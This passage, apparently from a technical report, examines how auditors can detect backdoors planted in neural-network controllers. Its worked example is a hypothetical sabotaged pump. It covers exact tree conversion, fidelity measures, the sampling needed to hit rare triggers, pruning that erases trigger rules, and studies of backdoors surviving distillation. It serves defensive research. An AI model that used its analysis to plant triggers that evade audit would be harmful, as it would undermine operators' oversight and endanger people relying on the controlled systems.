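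Trained networks usually have far fewer. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained small networks to sort points into clusters and then counted every piece. With 16 neurons in each layer, the average counts were:

| Hidden layers | Pieces, 4 inputs | Upper limit, 4 inputs | Pieces, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 6.3 million | 269,000 |
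| 3 | 223,000 | 16 billion | 1.78 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 40 trillion | 5.03 million |

A network with a single layer has exactly as many pieces as the limit allows, but with four layers and four inputs the actual count is about 60 million times smaller than the limit. Even so, adding one input to the deepest networks multiplied the count by eight. Gaines and Bi abandoned a full count after eight million pieces for a network with eight inputs and 128 neurons, trained to predict house prices.

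They also prove that a piece has on average at most 2d faces, however large the network is. The pump has three readings, so a typical piece needs at most about six inequalities. As a network grows, the number of pieces increases, but their descriptions stay short on average.

An auditor cannot easily predict how large a converted tree will be. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's linear pieces is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no method can do it in polynomial time for every network unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more layers, under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time method can even estimate the count to within an exponential factor for every network. These are worst-case results, and the practical course is to start a conversion and see whether it finishes.

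### Tests on small controllers

The algorithm was tested on two standard control tasks. In MountainCar, the network has two inputs and three actions and must get a car out of a valley. In CartPole, it has four inputs and two actions and must balance a pole. The algorithm converted every trained network in under 60 seconds. The trees grew faster with network size for CartPole than for MountainCar, as expected from the bound, because CartPole has more inputs.

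The conversion was meant to speed up verification, in which software proves a property for a whole range of starting states. For MountainCar, the property was that the car reaches the top within a set number of steps. The most direct approach is to write all the steps as one logical formula, with a copy of the controller for each step. With a network that had one hidden neuron, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds for anything beyond 38 steps, but it reached 64 steps with the equivalent three-leaf tree. For CartPole, this approach failed beyond 10 steps for every controller, converted or not.

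A less exact verification method advances one or two steps at a time, each time enclosing the reachable states in a rectangle. With this method, using the trees made verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar over 200 steps, but at most twice as fast for CartPole over 25 steps. Deeper networks gained more. The trees help because each test is a formula in the input readings, so the solver does not have to track the hidden neurons. Any property proved for the tree also holds for the network, whereas a property proved for a tree fitted by VIPER may not.

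Very small networks can produce rules that a person can understand at a glance. Orfanos and Lelis trained a controller with a single hidden neuron for a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration. They converted it into a tree and dropped the terms that had little effect. The resulting rule accelerates the car left when it is moving left and right otherwise. It scored 92.2, compared with 92.8 for the unsimplified tree, and a score of 90 counts as solving the task. They kept their networks small to get readable rules, but an auditor has to work with the network supplied, and an attacker who supplies it can choose its size.

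### The largest conversions so far

A program can also list the pieces without building a tree. It starts with the piece containing any chosen state, finds which of its inequalities form its faces, crosses each face into the neighboring piece, and repeats this until it finds no new pieces. The list contains the same information as the tree, except for the final comparison of outputs.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, do this layer by layer. The part of a later layer that lies inside one piece of an earlier layer does not depend on what happens in the other pieces, so 64 processor cores can share the work with little coordination. They tested the program on several published controllers, each within a bounded set of states:

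| Controller | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 2 layers of 64 | 734 | 4.6 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 39,835 | 8 seconds |
| Rejoin | 8 | 2 layers of 256 | 6,370,164 | 16 minutes |

ACAS Xu is a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Two earlier programs took about 6 and 20 minutes on the ACAS Xu network in the table, and neither finished Rejoin within an hour. Rejoin appears to be the largest controller with a published complete list of pieces. It has nearly 9,000 times as many pieces as the lunar lander, even though both have the same number of inputs, so the number of inputs alone is a poor predictor of how much computation the conversion takes.

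These results have two limits for an auditor. To cope with rounding errors, the program skips any piece too thin to contain a ball of a certain tiny radius, so the list is exact only down to that size, though a trigger that an attacker could use in practice would need to be wider. The program also could not have listed the pieces of the neural controllers in the paper's own stability tests, because those controllers use tanh. In those tests it divided up a separate ReLU network, trained to help prove that the system settles down.

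### Where the backdoor ends up

An exact tree for the pump must contain the hidden rule, with the action "stop" at the leaf that covers the state h = 0.95, q = 0.41 and p = 0.71. Nobody appears to have tried an exact conversion on a backdoored controller, but the equivalence theorem holds for any weights.

Finding that leaf is harder. The pump's trigger region covers 0.004% of the space of possible readings. If the network divided that space into 10,000 pieces, the average piece would be two and a half times as large as the trigger region, so the leaf would not stand out by its size. The boundaries of unrelated neurons could also cut the trigger region into several leaves that don't have the shape of the original box, and every test leading to them could involve all three readings at once. A person checking one piece a minute for eight hours a day would need 83 working days to go through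 the ACAS Xu list and about 53 years for Rejoin.

Software can search the leaves much faster if the auditor knows what to ask. For the pump, the auditor could ask whether the network ever stops it when the level is above 0.9. Solving one linear program per leaf answers this and finds every such state, except any in pieces too thin to list. Like the collision subtrees that Farooq and Iqbal recommend, this search requires the auditor to name the harm in advance. Otherwise, the auditor has to judge which of thousands of leaves look odd.

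### Converting only part of the state space

To answer the same question with less work, the algorithm can start from a node that contains only the states with h above 0.9. Its guarantee then holds throughout that tenth of the space but not outside it. Bounds based on what the plant can physically do would exclude the robot's body angle of 5, a trigger that relies on a falsified sensor, so an auditor should use the full range of values that the sensors can report.

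Another option is to fix most of the readings and convert what remains. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, convert a network exactly along a straight line between two states. If a first-layer neuron's sum is Q at one end and R at the other, it reaches zero at the fraction

α = −Q / (R − Q)

of the way along. If α lies between 0 and 1, the neuron switches there and a new segment begins. The method then repeats the calculation for the next layer within each segment. With H layers of n neurons, the number of segments grows at most like n^H, regardless of the number of inputs. In practice the calculation often takes seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

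They applied this to an ACAS Xu network, varying only the distance to an oncoming aircraft. They found a short section of "strong left" advice within a stretch that was otherwise "weak left". An earlier plot had missed it because the sampled points were too far apart. Nobody planted that section, but it has the same form as a trigger region, so it is indirect evidence that exact methods can expose what sampling misses. *SyReNN* (2021) extends the idea to two-dimensional slices. It maps the same family of networks over every position of the other aircraft, with that aircraft's heading and both speeds fixed. Computing the exact map took less time than a rough approximation using 55 × 55 cells.

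A slice shows a trigger only if it passes through the trigger region. For the pump, a slice that varies level and inflow must fix the pressure between 0.70 and 0.72. An auditor who spaced the slices 0.02 apart would need only about 50 to be sure of hitting that range. If the trigger confined each of ten readings to a range that narrow, the auditor would need about 39 trillion slices to be equally sure. The auditor also would not know the trigger's width, and so could not be sure that any spacing was fine enough.

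Some conversions save work by building only the branches that data reach. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, run a set of examples through the network, record the activation patterns that occur, and build branches only for those. In their tests on small classification tasks, the running time grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an earlier exact method. They extrapolate that a network with 10,000 neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert and could need up to 630 gigabytes of memory. The resulting tree matches the network exactly for states whose activation pattern appeared in the examples, although they describe the two as exactly equivalent.

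Orfanos and Lelis offer similar pruning as an option and call it an approximation. Their networks with 32 neurons used only about 200 to 5,000 patterns over 100 runs of each of eight control tasks, so pruning makes the tree far smaller. But if the trigger region lies in pieces that normal operation never visits, both methods omit it, much as Ringer and Tokic's pruning removes the leaves that a fitted tree seldom uses. Monke and colleagues' tree can gain a new branch later if a state with an unfamiliar pattern occurs. In the pump example, that might not happen until the tank is nearly full and the network has already stopped the pump.

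## Why high average fidelity can miss a rare trigger

When an exact conversion takes too long or produces too many leaves, an auditor has to fit a surrogate to examples and then decide how far to trust it. Most papers on distillation report the surrogate's *reward*, which measures how well it runs the plant. Some also report its *operating fidelity*, which measures how often it picks the network's action during normal running:

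operating fidelity = P(surrogate(s) = network(s)), with s drawn from the operating distribution

A search for backdoors depends on *worst-case fidelity*, the lowest agreement in any region of states, however small the region is and however seldom the plant enters it:

worst-case fidelity = the minimum, over all regions R, of P(surrogate(s) = network(s) | s in R)

These numbers can differ widely. Suppose the pump's trigger occurs once in a million operating steps, and the surrogate is the one-question tree that runs the pump whenever h is above 0.6. The tree earns slightly more reward than the network because it never floods the room. Its operating fidelity is 99.9999%. Its fidelity is 99.996% on states drawn uniformly from the whole space of readings, because the trigger region has a volume of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004. The tree and the network never agree inside that region, so the worst-case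 fidelity is zero.

If a surrogate matches the policy everywhere except when the backdoor is triggered, its average fidelity is one minus the probability of the trigger. The attacker chooses that probability, and a rarer trigger gives the surrogate higher fidelity.

### Good control needs little agreement

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, measured how closely a tree has to match a network before it performs as well. For their main task, MountainCar, they trained ordinary trees and "soft" trees, whose tests give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, on 167,085 of the network's decisions. They then compared each tree's actions with the network's on a grid of 100 positions by 100 speeds. Agreement of about 80% was enough for performance comparable to the network's. A tree can therefore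 differ from the network on a fifth of the grid and still drive about as well. That fifth is 5,000 times the share of space that the pump's trigger takes up.

The 80% is fidelity over a grid that counts every state equally, rather than fidelity in operation. On cart-pole, Dahlin and colleagues note that every run starts with the pole nearly upright, so the grid probably includes many states that a good controller seldom meets. A grid is therefore a poor guide to agreement in ordinary runs, but if it is fine enough, it is a better place than those runs to look for a trigger. For the pump, a grid with 100 evenly spaced values per reading, as for MountainCar, would have 40 of its million points inside the trigger region, while one with ten values per reading, as for cart-pole, would have none.

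A surrogate can also earn a perfect reward while controlling the system differently from the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, the distilled tree kept a pole upright for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs, but it jumped rapidly between a few levels of force where the network had varied the force smoothly. When actions are continuous, the two outputs almost never match exactly, so an auditor has to choose a tolerance for a fidelity score to be meaningful. A loose tolerance could hide a small change in the actions caused by sabotage.

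Fidelity rises slowly as trees grow. When Farooq and Iqbal let their drone trees grow from 15 levels of questions to 20, the number of questions rose from about 1,800 to about 4,200, but fidelity rose only from 97.9% to 98.3%. Missing the pump's trigger lowers fidelity by 0.004 of a percentage point, a hundredth of that gain.

The size of the test set also limits what a fidelity score can show. If a surrogate agrees with the network on all of n independent test states, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n. Farooq and Iqbal tested on 20,000 states, so even a perfect score could not have ruled out a disagreement rate of about 0.015%, nearly four times the volume of the pump's trigger region.

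### How many states it takes to hit the trigger

If each sampled state has probability p of falling in the trigger region, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For the pump's operating data, p is one in a million. A log of 100,000 states therefore misses the trigger with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, pn has to be about 3, so n has to be about 3/p:

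| Where the states come from | Chance of a hit per state | States needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| Uniform over all readings | 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |
| Uniform, one more sensor pinned | 1 in 1.25 million | 3.7 million |
| Uniform, two more sensors pinned | 1 in 62.5 million | 187 million |

"Pinned" means that the trigger also requires the extra sensor to read within a window 0.02 wide. Each pinned sensor multiplies the uniform figure by 50. Uniform sampling beats the operating log by a factor of 40 for the original pump, but one more pinned sensor makes it the worse choice if the operating frequency stays the same.

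How long it takes to collect three million operating states depends on the plant. The heating controller described earlier acts every 180 seconds, so logging that many states would take 17 years. A simulator could produce them in about 900 of the seven-day runs that the engineers used for training. The formula also assumes that states are independent, but successive states in a run resemble each other. If the pump's trigger lasts ten steps each time, a rate of one step in a million means one occurrence per ten million steps, and the auditor needs about 30 million steps.

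A good controller makes the problem worse by keeping the plant in a small part of the state space. *Putting the Iterative Training of Decision Trees to the Test* (Engelhardt, Meinen and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a real pendulum on a motorized cart, which a network had learned to swing up and balance. Trees fitted to the network's own runs rarely got the pendulum upright, even though the researchers had cut each run from 1,000 steps to the first 350 to keep examples of a balanced pendulum from far outnumbering the rest. After seven rounds of a procedure much like DAgger, the best tree performed on par with the network. The same procedure would not help with the pump's trigger, because a tree can run the pump well without learning the trigger.

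Uniform sampling produces many physically impossible combinations of readings, and fitting them leaves a tree of limited size with fewer leaves for normal operation. As a compromise, an auditor could draw half the states uniformly and half from normal operation, but this doubles the total needed for the same number of uniform states.

### Losing the rule after a hit

If the auditor draws 100,000 states uniformly at random, on average four of them are in the trigger region. The data now contain the backdoor, but the tree may still leave it out.

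CART's first question is whether h is above 0.6. This puts 40,000 states on one side, and the network runs the pump in all but the four triggered ones. To separate those four, the tree needs five more questions. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, give the measure needed to work out what the extra questions are worth. It multiplies a group's Gini impurity by the share of all states that the group contains:

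H = P(group) × (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)

A split's gain is how much it lowers the total H. Here H is 0.4 × (1 − 0.9999² − 0.0001²), or about 0.00008. Separating the four states completely brings H to zero, so all five questions together gain 0.00008, whereas the first question, about h and 0.6, gained 0.48.

CART also has to find the five questions one at a time. With average numbers of states in each region, it would choose them in this order:

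| Question added | States left with the four triggered ones | Gain, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| h > 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| p ≥ 0.70 | 3,000 | 0.07 |
| p ≤ 0.72 | 200 | 1.5 |
| q ≤ 0.42 | 84 | 2.2 |
| q ≥ 0.40 | 4 | 76 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the last split, but CART chooses each split by its immediate gain. A setting that rejects splits with tiny gains would stop the search at the top row. A limit on the number of leaves could have the same effect, because splits that capture almost any other variation in the network's decisions would have a larger immediate gain and be chosen first.

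*Cost-complexity pruning* is fairer because it judges a branch as a whole. It looks for the tree that minimizes total impurity plus a charge α for every leaf. A branch is worth keeping only if α is below its *effective α*:

effective α = (impurity of the branch as one leaf − total impurity of its leaves) / (number of leaves − 1)

The scikit-learn guide *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning* explains that the procedure removes the branch with the smallest effective α first. The pump's trigger branch has six leaves, so its effective α is 0.00008/5 = 0.000016. Any α between that and 0.48 removes the whole backdoor and keeps only the split that compares h with 0.6.

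This threshold depends on the trigger's share of the data, not on the number of hits, so drawing more uniform states makes a hit more likely but does not protect the rule from pruning. In operating data, the trigger's share is 40 times smaller, and the threshold drops to 0.0000004.

Pruning is optional, and scikit-learn's default α is 0 (no pruning), according to OpenML, an archive of machine-learning experiments. An auditor who keeps the default and sets no other limit gets a tree that contains the trigger rule, along with every other irregularity in the samples. Another common setting, the minimum number of examples per leaf, hides the rule when set to nine or more, because the four sabotaged examples then share a leaf with at least five normal ones, and the majority determines the leaf's prediction.

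Merging neighboring leaves that give the same action is a safe form of pruning because it changes no decision. Engelhardt and colleagues used it to reduce their best pendulum tree from 600 leaves to 498. They suggest that branches the plant seldom visits could also be removed. Like Ringer and Tokic's pruning, this could remove a trigger rule.

### Why VIPER's weighting does not solve the problem

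VIPER (Bastani et al.) gives extra weight to serious mistakes, but only in states that the rollouts have already reached. The weighting therefore doesn't help expose a dangerous trigger that is too rare to appear in those rollouts.

Nine times in ten, a sample of 100,000 independent operating states contains no example of the pump's trigger, so the weighting has nothing to act on. Otherwise, the sample most likely contains just one triggered state, and accurate value estimates give that state zero weight, as explained earlier. If false estimates give it a large weight, repeated copies of it could survive pruning, but copies of a single point provide no information about how wide the trigger region is.

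### Choosing better states to query

The general remedy for rare events is *importance sampling*, which draws from a distribution that produces the event more often and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork (2026)* gives the standard estimate. If p(x) is the ordinary probability of a state and q(x) the probability under the new distribution, then

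estimated frequency = the average over all samples of [1 if x is in the event, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x)

Uniform sampling of the pump is a crude example. It hits the trigger 40 times as often as normal operation does, so each hit gets an average weight of 1/40. If the operating distribution is known well enough to compute p(x), an auditor who finds a trigger by uniform sampling can use these weights to estimate how often it would occur in the plant.

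The hard part is choosing q. If the auditor suspects that the attacker wants a flood and samples only states with h above 0.9, the number of samples needed falls from 75,000 to 7,500. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models (2024)* automates the choice for text models, using distributions that favor high-scoring inputs but still account for each input's original probability. Such a method needs a score that rises as the input gets closer to the event. A backdoor that a network learned from examples may provide one if the network's output changes gradually near the trigger. The output of the pump's program is the same just outside the trigger as it is far away, so it can't provide such a score.

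The 2017 method of Bastani and colleagues fits a smooth distribution to the available inputs. Each time it considers splitting a leaf, it draws new states inside that leaf and queries the network about them, so the deep parts of the tree never run short of examples. Its trees matched the original models better than CART's on every benchmark, with 81.3% agreement compared with 78.6% on MountainCar.

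Fresh sampling helps the tree complete a backdoor rule it has partly found. Once a leaf covers only states with h above 0.9 and p between 0.70 and 0.72, 2% of its volume is triggered, and 200 uniform draws would contain about four examples. Reaching that leaf is harder. In the leaf with h above 0.6, one state in 10,000 is triggered, so 200 draws (the number used for cart-pole) have a 2% chance of including one. If they include none, the leaf looks pure and the algorithm stops splitting it. Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples their tree approaches the one that unlimited data would give, but they measure closeness under the fitted distribution. If the auditor fitted that distribution to ordinary logs, a large disagreement in a rare region barely affects the measure.

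*Boundary sampling* concentrates on states where the network switches from one action to another. Qian and Zhao (2025) do this for video games in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*. They calculate how much each input contributed to the network's choice in states from 1,000 recorded games, and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. They take a point between each pair of clusters, convert it back into a state and run the network on that state to get its action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, so this gives 36 boundary points, on which they train a surrogate. The pump has two actions and would get a single point, presumably near h = 0.6. Because the clusters come from recorded play, a trigger that never occurred there has no cluster and no boundary.

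Boundary sampling is far more useful once the auditor has found a triggered state. From there, the auditor can change one reading until the network's action flips, then repeatedly halve the interval containing the edge. About ten queries locate an edge to within 0.001, so about 50 locate all five edges of the pump's trigger region. This bypasses CART and its pruning, but it requires the auditor to examine individual disagreements instead of an average.

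When the auditor has no clues about where a trigger lies, the simplest approach is a *minimum-volume rule*. The auditor chooses the volume v of the smallest region the audit must be able to detect, then samples each leaf of volume V until it has 3V/v uniform states. The leaves' volumes add up to 1, so the total is 3/v, the same 75,000 as before for a region the size of the pump's trigger. The rule saves no queries, but it keeps the auditor from accepting a large leaf after only a few dozen examples and forces a decision about how small a trigger the audit can risk missing.

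### Simplified models outside familiar data

The pump is invented, but real networks show a similar gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to close brackets in long nested strings. They then simplified part of each model's internal calculation by keeping only its few most important directions of variation, identified from 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar kinds of string. On strings with new bracket structures, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

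The gap also appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. With one component that copies names from earlier in a program simplified, the network matched the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, and on as little as 61% in programming languages it was not trained on.

One simplified model, made without any data, even did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets, so it made the original's behavior look better than it was. A pump tree that omits the trigger errs in the same direction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplification keeps the features a network represents most strongly and loses rare or weak ones. They think including unfamiliar data when fitting the simplified model might help, but a weak feature could still be lost. Similarly, the pump's four triggered states are in the data, but pruning removes them from the tree.

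The evidence is indirect because it comes from language models with simplified internals rather than controllers distilled into decision trees, and nobody had planted hidden behavior in the models. The unfamiliar inputs were also whole categories of text, which are much easier to sample than a narrow trigger region.

### Reporting fidelity by region

A single average can hide where a surrogate fails, so reporting fidelity separately for different situations is more informative. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between tree and network occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range. Only 7% occurred when a drone was within two grid cells of another, where a collision was possible. They use this to explain why their safety results carried over from the trees to the networks better than their task performance results did.

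However, the share of disagreements that occur close to another drone doesn't determine fidelity there, which also depends on how many states are that close. Since 2.1% of all states were disagreements, disagreements close to another drone made up about 0.15% of all states. If 5% of states were that close, fidelity there was about 97%. If only 0.5% were, it was about 71%. An auditor needs to know the fidelity within every region where a wrong action would do harm, and should sample extra states in any region that has too few to estimate it.

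Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, do without averages. They look for the largest difference D between the outputs of a model f and a trusted reference model f₀:

maximum deviation = the maximum of D(f(x), f₀(x)) over all x in C

C, the *certification set*, contains every input the model could conceivably face, however unlikely, such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If both models are trees that test one reading at a time, software can find the maximum exactly by comparing every pair of overlapping leaves. The pump's one-question tree and its full seven-leaf tree have seven such pairs, and the trees disagree on only one, which is the trigger region. The software can also report the maximum for each leaf.

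This comes closest to measuring worst-case fidelity directly, but it has two drawbacks for an audit. First, the exact method does not cover neural networks, so the auditor would need to convert the network exactly into a tree. The tree's tests combine several readings, so the auditor would then have to solve a linear program for each pair of leaves. Second, if the outputs are plain actions, every disagreement counts the same, so a harmless error in a threshold scores as badly as one that causes a flood. Wei and colleagues recommend comparing graded scores, such as the probability of each action. They treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, since two models may differ for good reasons.

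*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, discusses the same weakness as the "proxy fidelity problem". Researchers often study a simpler stand-in for a network, but the two can produce the same outputs by different internal methods, so the network may contain a mechanism for deception even if the stand-in doesn't. Someone auditing a controller for a backdoor is in a somewhat better position, because a backdoor affects which action the network takes, and the auditor can check that for any given state by querying the network. But a tree without a trigger rule still provides no evidence about how the network acts in states that nobody sampled.

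Barez and colleagues advise researchers to say what they examined and to word negative findings accordingly. An auditor of the pump could report that 75,000 uniformly drawn states showed no disagreement, and that a sample of this size had at least about a 95% chance of hitting any disagreement region with a volume of 0.00004 or more. If a controller had eight readings and its trigger confined each to a window of 0.02, the same number of states would have about a two in a billion chance of including one that activates the trigger.

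## What happens to a backdoor when a network is distilled

The sampling arithmetic implies that a surrogate fitted to ordinary operating data will usually leave out a rare trigger. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested this by distilling a backdoored control policy into a tree, linear rules or a program. The methods for such a test exist, since Rathbun and colleagues have backdoored networks that control simulated robots, and VIPER fits trees to similar networks.

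Two published defenses come close to distilling a backdoored control policy into a decision tree. *AntidoteRT* (2022) fits decision trees to a backdoored network, but the network classifies images, and the trees split on the values of neurons inside it instead of on its inputs. The resulting rules give combinations of neuron values that lead to a wrong label but don't show what in the image causes those values, so the method needs a separate step to locate the trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) works on control policies and needs only the ability to query them. It searches for sequences of moves by an opponent that make the policy perform badly, and during operation it replaces the policy's actions when it detects such a pattern. It searches a tree of possible move sequences, not a decision tree, and it produces no readable copy of the policy.

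The experiments below therefore cover only related cases. In nearly all of them the student is another neural network, and most of the teachers are image classifiers or language models. They bear on whether a backdoor reaches the student at all, which it must do before anyone can read it there.

### Distilling on clean data

Security researchers have mostly studied distillation as a way to remove backdoors. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, start from a user who has downloaded a suspicious image classifier and owns a few thousand clean images without labels. The user runs the classifier on each image, records the probability it gives each class, and trains a student to give the same probabilities. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

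D(T ‖ S) = the sum over all classes k of T(k) × log[T(k) / S(k)]

Here T(k) and S(k) are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to class k. The divergence is zero only if T(k) and S(k) are equal for every class.

One of the teachers had a BadNets backdoor, in which a small pattern added to an image makes the classifier give the attacker's chosen label. Distillation on 5,000 clean images cut the attack success rate from 99.93% to 3.00%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.76% to 92.15%. Success rates for three other kinds of trigger fell from above 91% to below 5%. Training the suspicious network further on labeled clean images was much less reliable and left one of those three at 97%. Pang and colleagues attribute their result to the absence of triggers in the distillation images, which leaves the student with no examples of the backdoor behavior to copy.

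Pang and colleagues' student shares the teacher's architecture and starts with part of the teacher's weights. Before training, they overwrite a random share of the weights with fresh values. They overwrite more in the deeper layers, where they can break the link between trigger and label without destroying much else. The remaining weights probably help explain how the student stayed so accurate with so few images. A tree inherits no weights and must learn even ordinary behavior from examples, so it may lose more performance, but a backdoor cannot reach it through leftover weights.

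Removal also works when the student cannot reuse any of the teacher's weights. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) distilled a large classifier into a smaller one with a different architecture, using clean images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The success rate of a BadNets trigger fell from 99.11% to 0.11%, which is about chance. Three other artificial triggers ended below 1%. But Lee and colleagues also show that a backdoor can survive distillation if its trigger occurs naturally in the clean data.

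In a controller, that would be a trigger made of readings that occur in normal operation. A surrogate fitted to the operating log could then learn the sabotage. But the log would also contain examples of it, so an auditor would be much more likely to notice it than in the pump example.

### Inputs that carry the backdoor across

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, study users who have no clean data and must make up their own inputs. One established method trains a generator, a second network that produces synthetic images. The generator and the student pull in opposite directions:

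generator: make D(T(x) ‖ S(x)) as large as possible
student: make D(T(x) ‖ S(x)) as small as possible

The student therefore always trains on images where its output still differs from the teacher's. It starts without a backdoor, so adding the trigger to an image changes the teacher's output but not the student's. Anything that resembles the trigger increases this difference, so the generator can find it without any information about the trigger. The student then learns the teacher's response to those images along with the rest of its behavior.

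The table compares attack success rates for BadNets triggers. The last three rows use the same backdoored teacher, so the large differences between them come from how the students were trained.

| Source | Student's training inputs | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 5,000 clean images, with some weights kept | 99.93% | 3.00% |
| Lee and colleagues | Clean ImageNet images | 99.11% | 0.11% |
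| Hong and colleagues | Clean images | 99.9% | 4.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | Synthetic images from a generator | 99.9% | 96.9% |
| Hong and colleagues | Patches cut from one large image | 99.9% | 99.6% |

The result for the patches is surprising because nobody put a trigger in them and they were made without the backdoored teacher. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities for images without the trigger can still pass on a backdoor. They suggest that ordinary distortions of a picture sometimes produce a pattern similar to another trigger, which looks like random noise. An input may therefore not have to match the attacker's trigger exactly, as long as the network reacts to it similarly.

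Artificial inputs do not always transfer a backdoor. With the generator, three of ten triggers had a success rate above 90% on the student, and three stayed below 10%. Triggers spread over the whole image tended to fail. When the teacher was a deeper network, even the BadNets trigger from the table had a success rate of only 4.6%. So a student without a backdoor is weak evidence that its teacher is clean, even if the training inputs ranged far beyond ordinary data.

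For a controller, states from normal operation are the nearest equivalent of clean images, and states drawn uniformly from all possible readings are closer to the artificial images. The comparison is loose because an image classifier can react to patterns that only resemble its trigger, while the pump's trigger covers a range of readings with exact limits.

### What the training examples must contain

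These experiments fit a simple rule: a student learns the backdoor only if its training inputs activate it. For a tree fitted to nothing but states and actions, this follows from a short argument. Let f be the backdoored network, and let g be an imaginary clean network that chooses the same action as f everywhere outside the trigger region. If none of the training states lies in that region, then

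(s, f(s)) = (s, g(s)) for every training state s

CART receives only this list of pairs, so it builds the same tree from either network, and the tree cannot reveal which one the vendor delivered. The same is true of DAgger, because both networks produce the same first tree, which visits the same states in the next round, and so on. Even when the examples do contain a trigger, pruning or a size limit can remove it from the tree.

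The argument fails if the student receives more than the teacher's choices. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested this with language models that had learned to refuse any request containing a trigger. Students trained on text that the teacher had written without the trigger refused 1.72% of triggered requests, slightly less than the 2.19% for models that had not been distilled. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every next word, also without seeing the backdoor activated, refused 20.47% on average. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a trigger designed to survive distillation, but three ordinary triggers reached between 41.5% and 46% in the same student.

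Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, appear to contradict this. Their students also learned from the teacher's probabilities, yet when no training prompt contained the trigger, students in all three model families reacted to it no more than to harmless strings of the same length. Much of the difference may come from how the two teams count refusals. Sumit and colleagues count only the exact sentence that the attacker planted. By that standard, the students of Mansurov and colleagues also scored 0.0% in every condition, and their refusals showed up only when another language model judged the meaning of each answer. Those students had apparently learned a tendency to refuse, but not the planted wording. A controller with continuous actions could similarly show, for example, a weaker version of the sabotaged braking, which a test for only the full effect would miss.

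A tree fitted to the network's actions, like the students trained only on written text, learns from the network's choices without their probabilities. Fitting it to the action probabilities would provide more information, but a tree can make little use of it. Each leaf's output depends only on the examples in that leaf, so slightly distorted probabilities elsewhere cannot put a sabotaged action into a region that has no examples of it. In a neural student, the same weights process every input, so a change learned on one input can spread to others. This is a reason to expect less leakage into trees than into neural students, but no experiment supports it.

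### When the examples include the trigger

In their main experiment, Sumit and colleagues added a rare two-letter string to 150 of 3,000 training prompts. The students refused 95% to 97% of triggered requests when the string came at the end of the prompt. Sixty triggered prompts had not been enough for the smallest student to learn the backdoor. Two of the three model families learned it almost as well without a teacher, from the same prompts with the refusal already written in, but the third needed the teacher.

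The training examples also largely determined where the backdoor worked. Three teachers from the Gemma family had learned the trigger at the end of a prompt but also reacted to it in the middle, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of the time. Their students, which had seen the trigger only at the end, refused 85% to 88% of requests with it there but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. In another version of the experiment, which placed the trigger at random positions, the Gemma students were less precise than their teachers, refusing 26% of requests containing a harmless string compared with the teachers' 14%.

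An auditor who finds a trigger rule in a surrogate should therefore not assume that its edges match those of the network's trigger region. Suppose that all the triggered states in the pump's data have a level above 0.95. The lower edge of the tree's rule could then fall anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, and the tree would run the pump between 0.90 and that edge, where the network stops it. The auditor can find where the sabotage begins only by querying the network further.

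For control policies, the clearest evidence that imitation can transfer a backdoor comes from a network that Wang and colleagues trained to lose a game when its opponent made a trigger move. In some training episodes, the opponent made that move and the player began to lose, and in the rest the player behaved normally. The network learned both behaviors.

The trigger move in these games is short, and Wang and colleagues wanted the policy to keep it in memory for as long as possible. A tree that receives only the current state cannot represent a policy with memory. The same state would appear in its data with both the normal action and the sabotaged one, and CART would treat the rarer action as noise. To copy such a policy, the auditor would have to give the tree some recent history as additional input.

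### Cleaning a robot's policy

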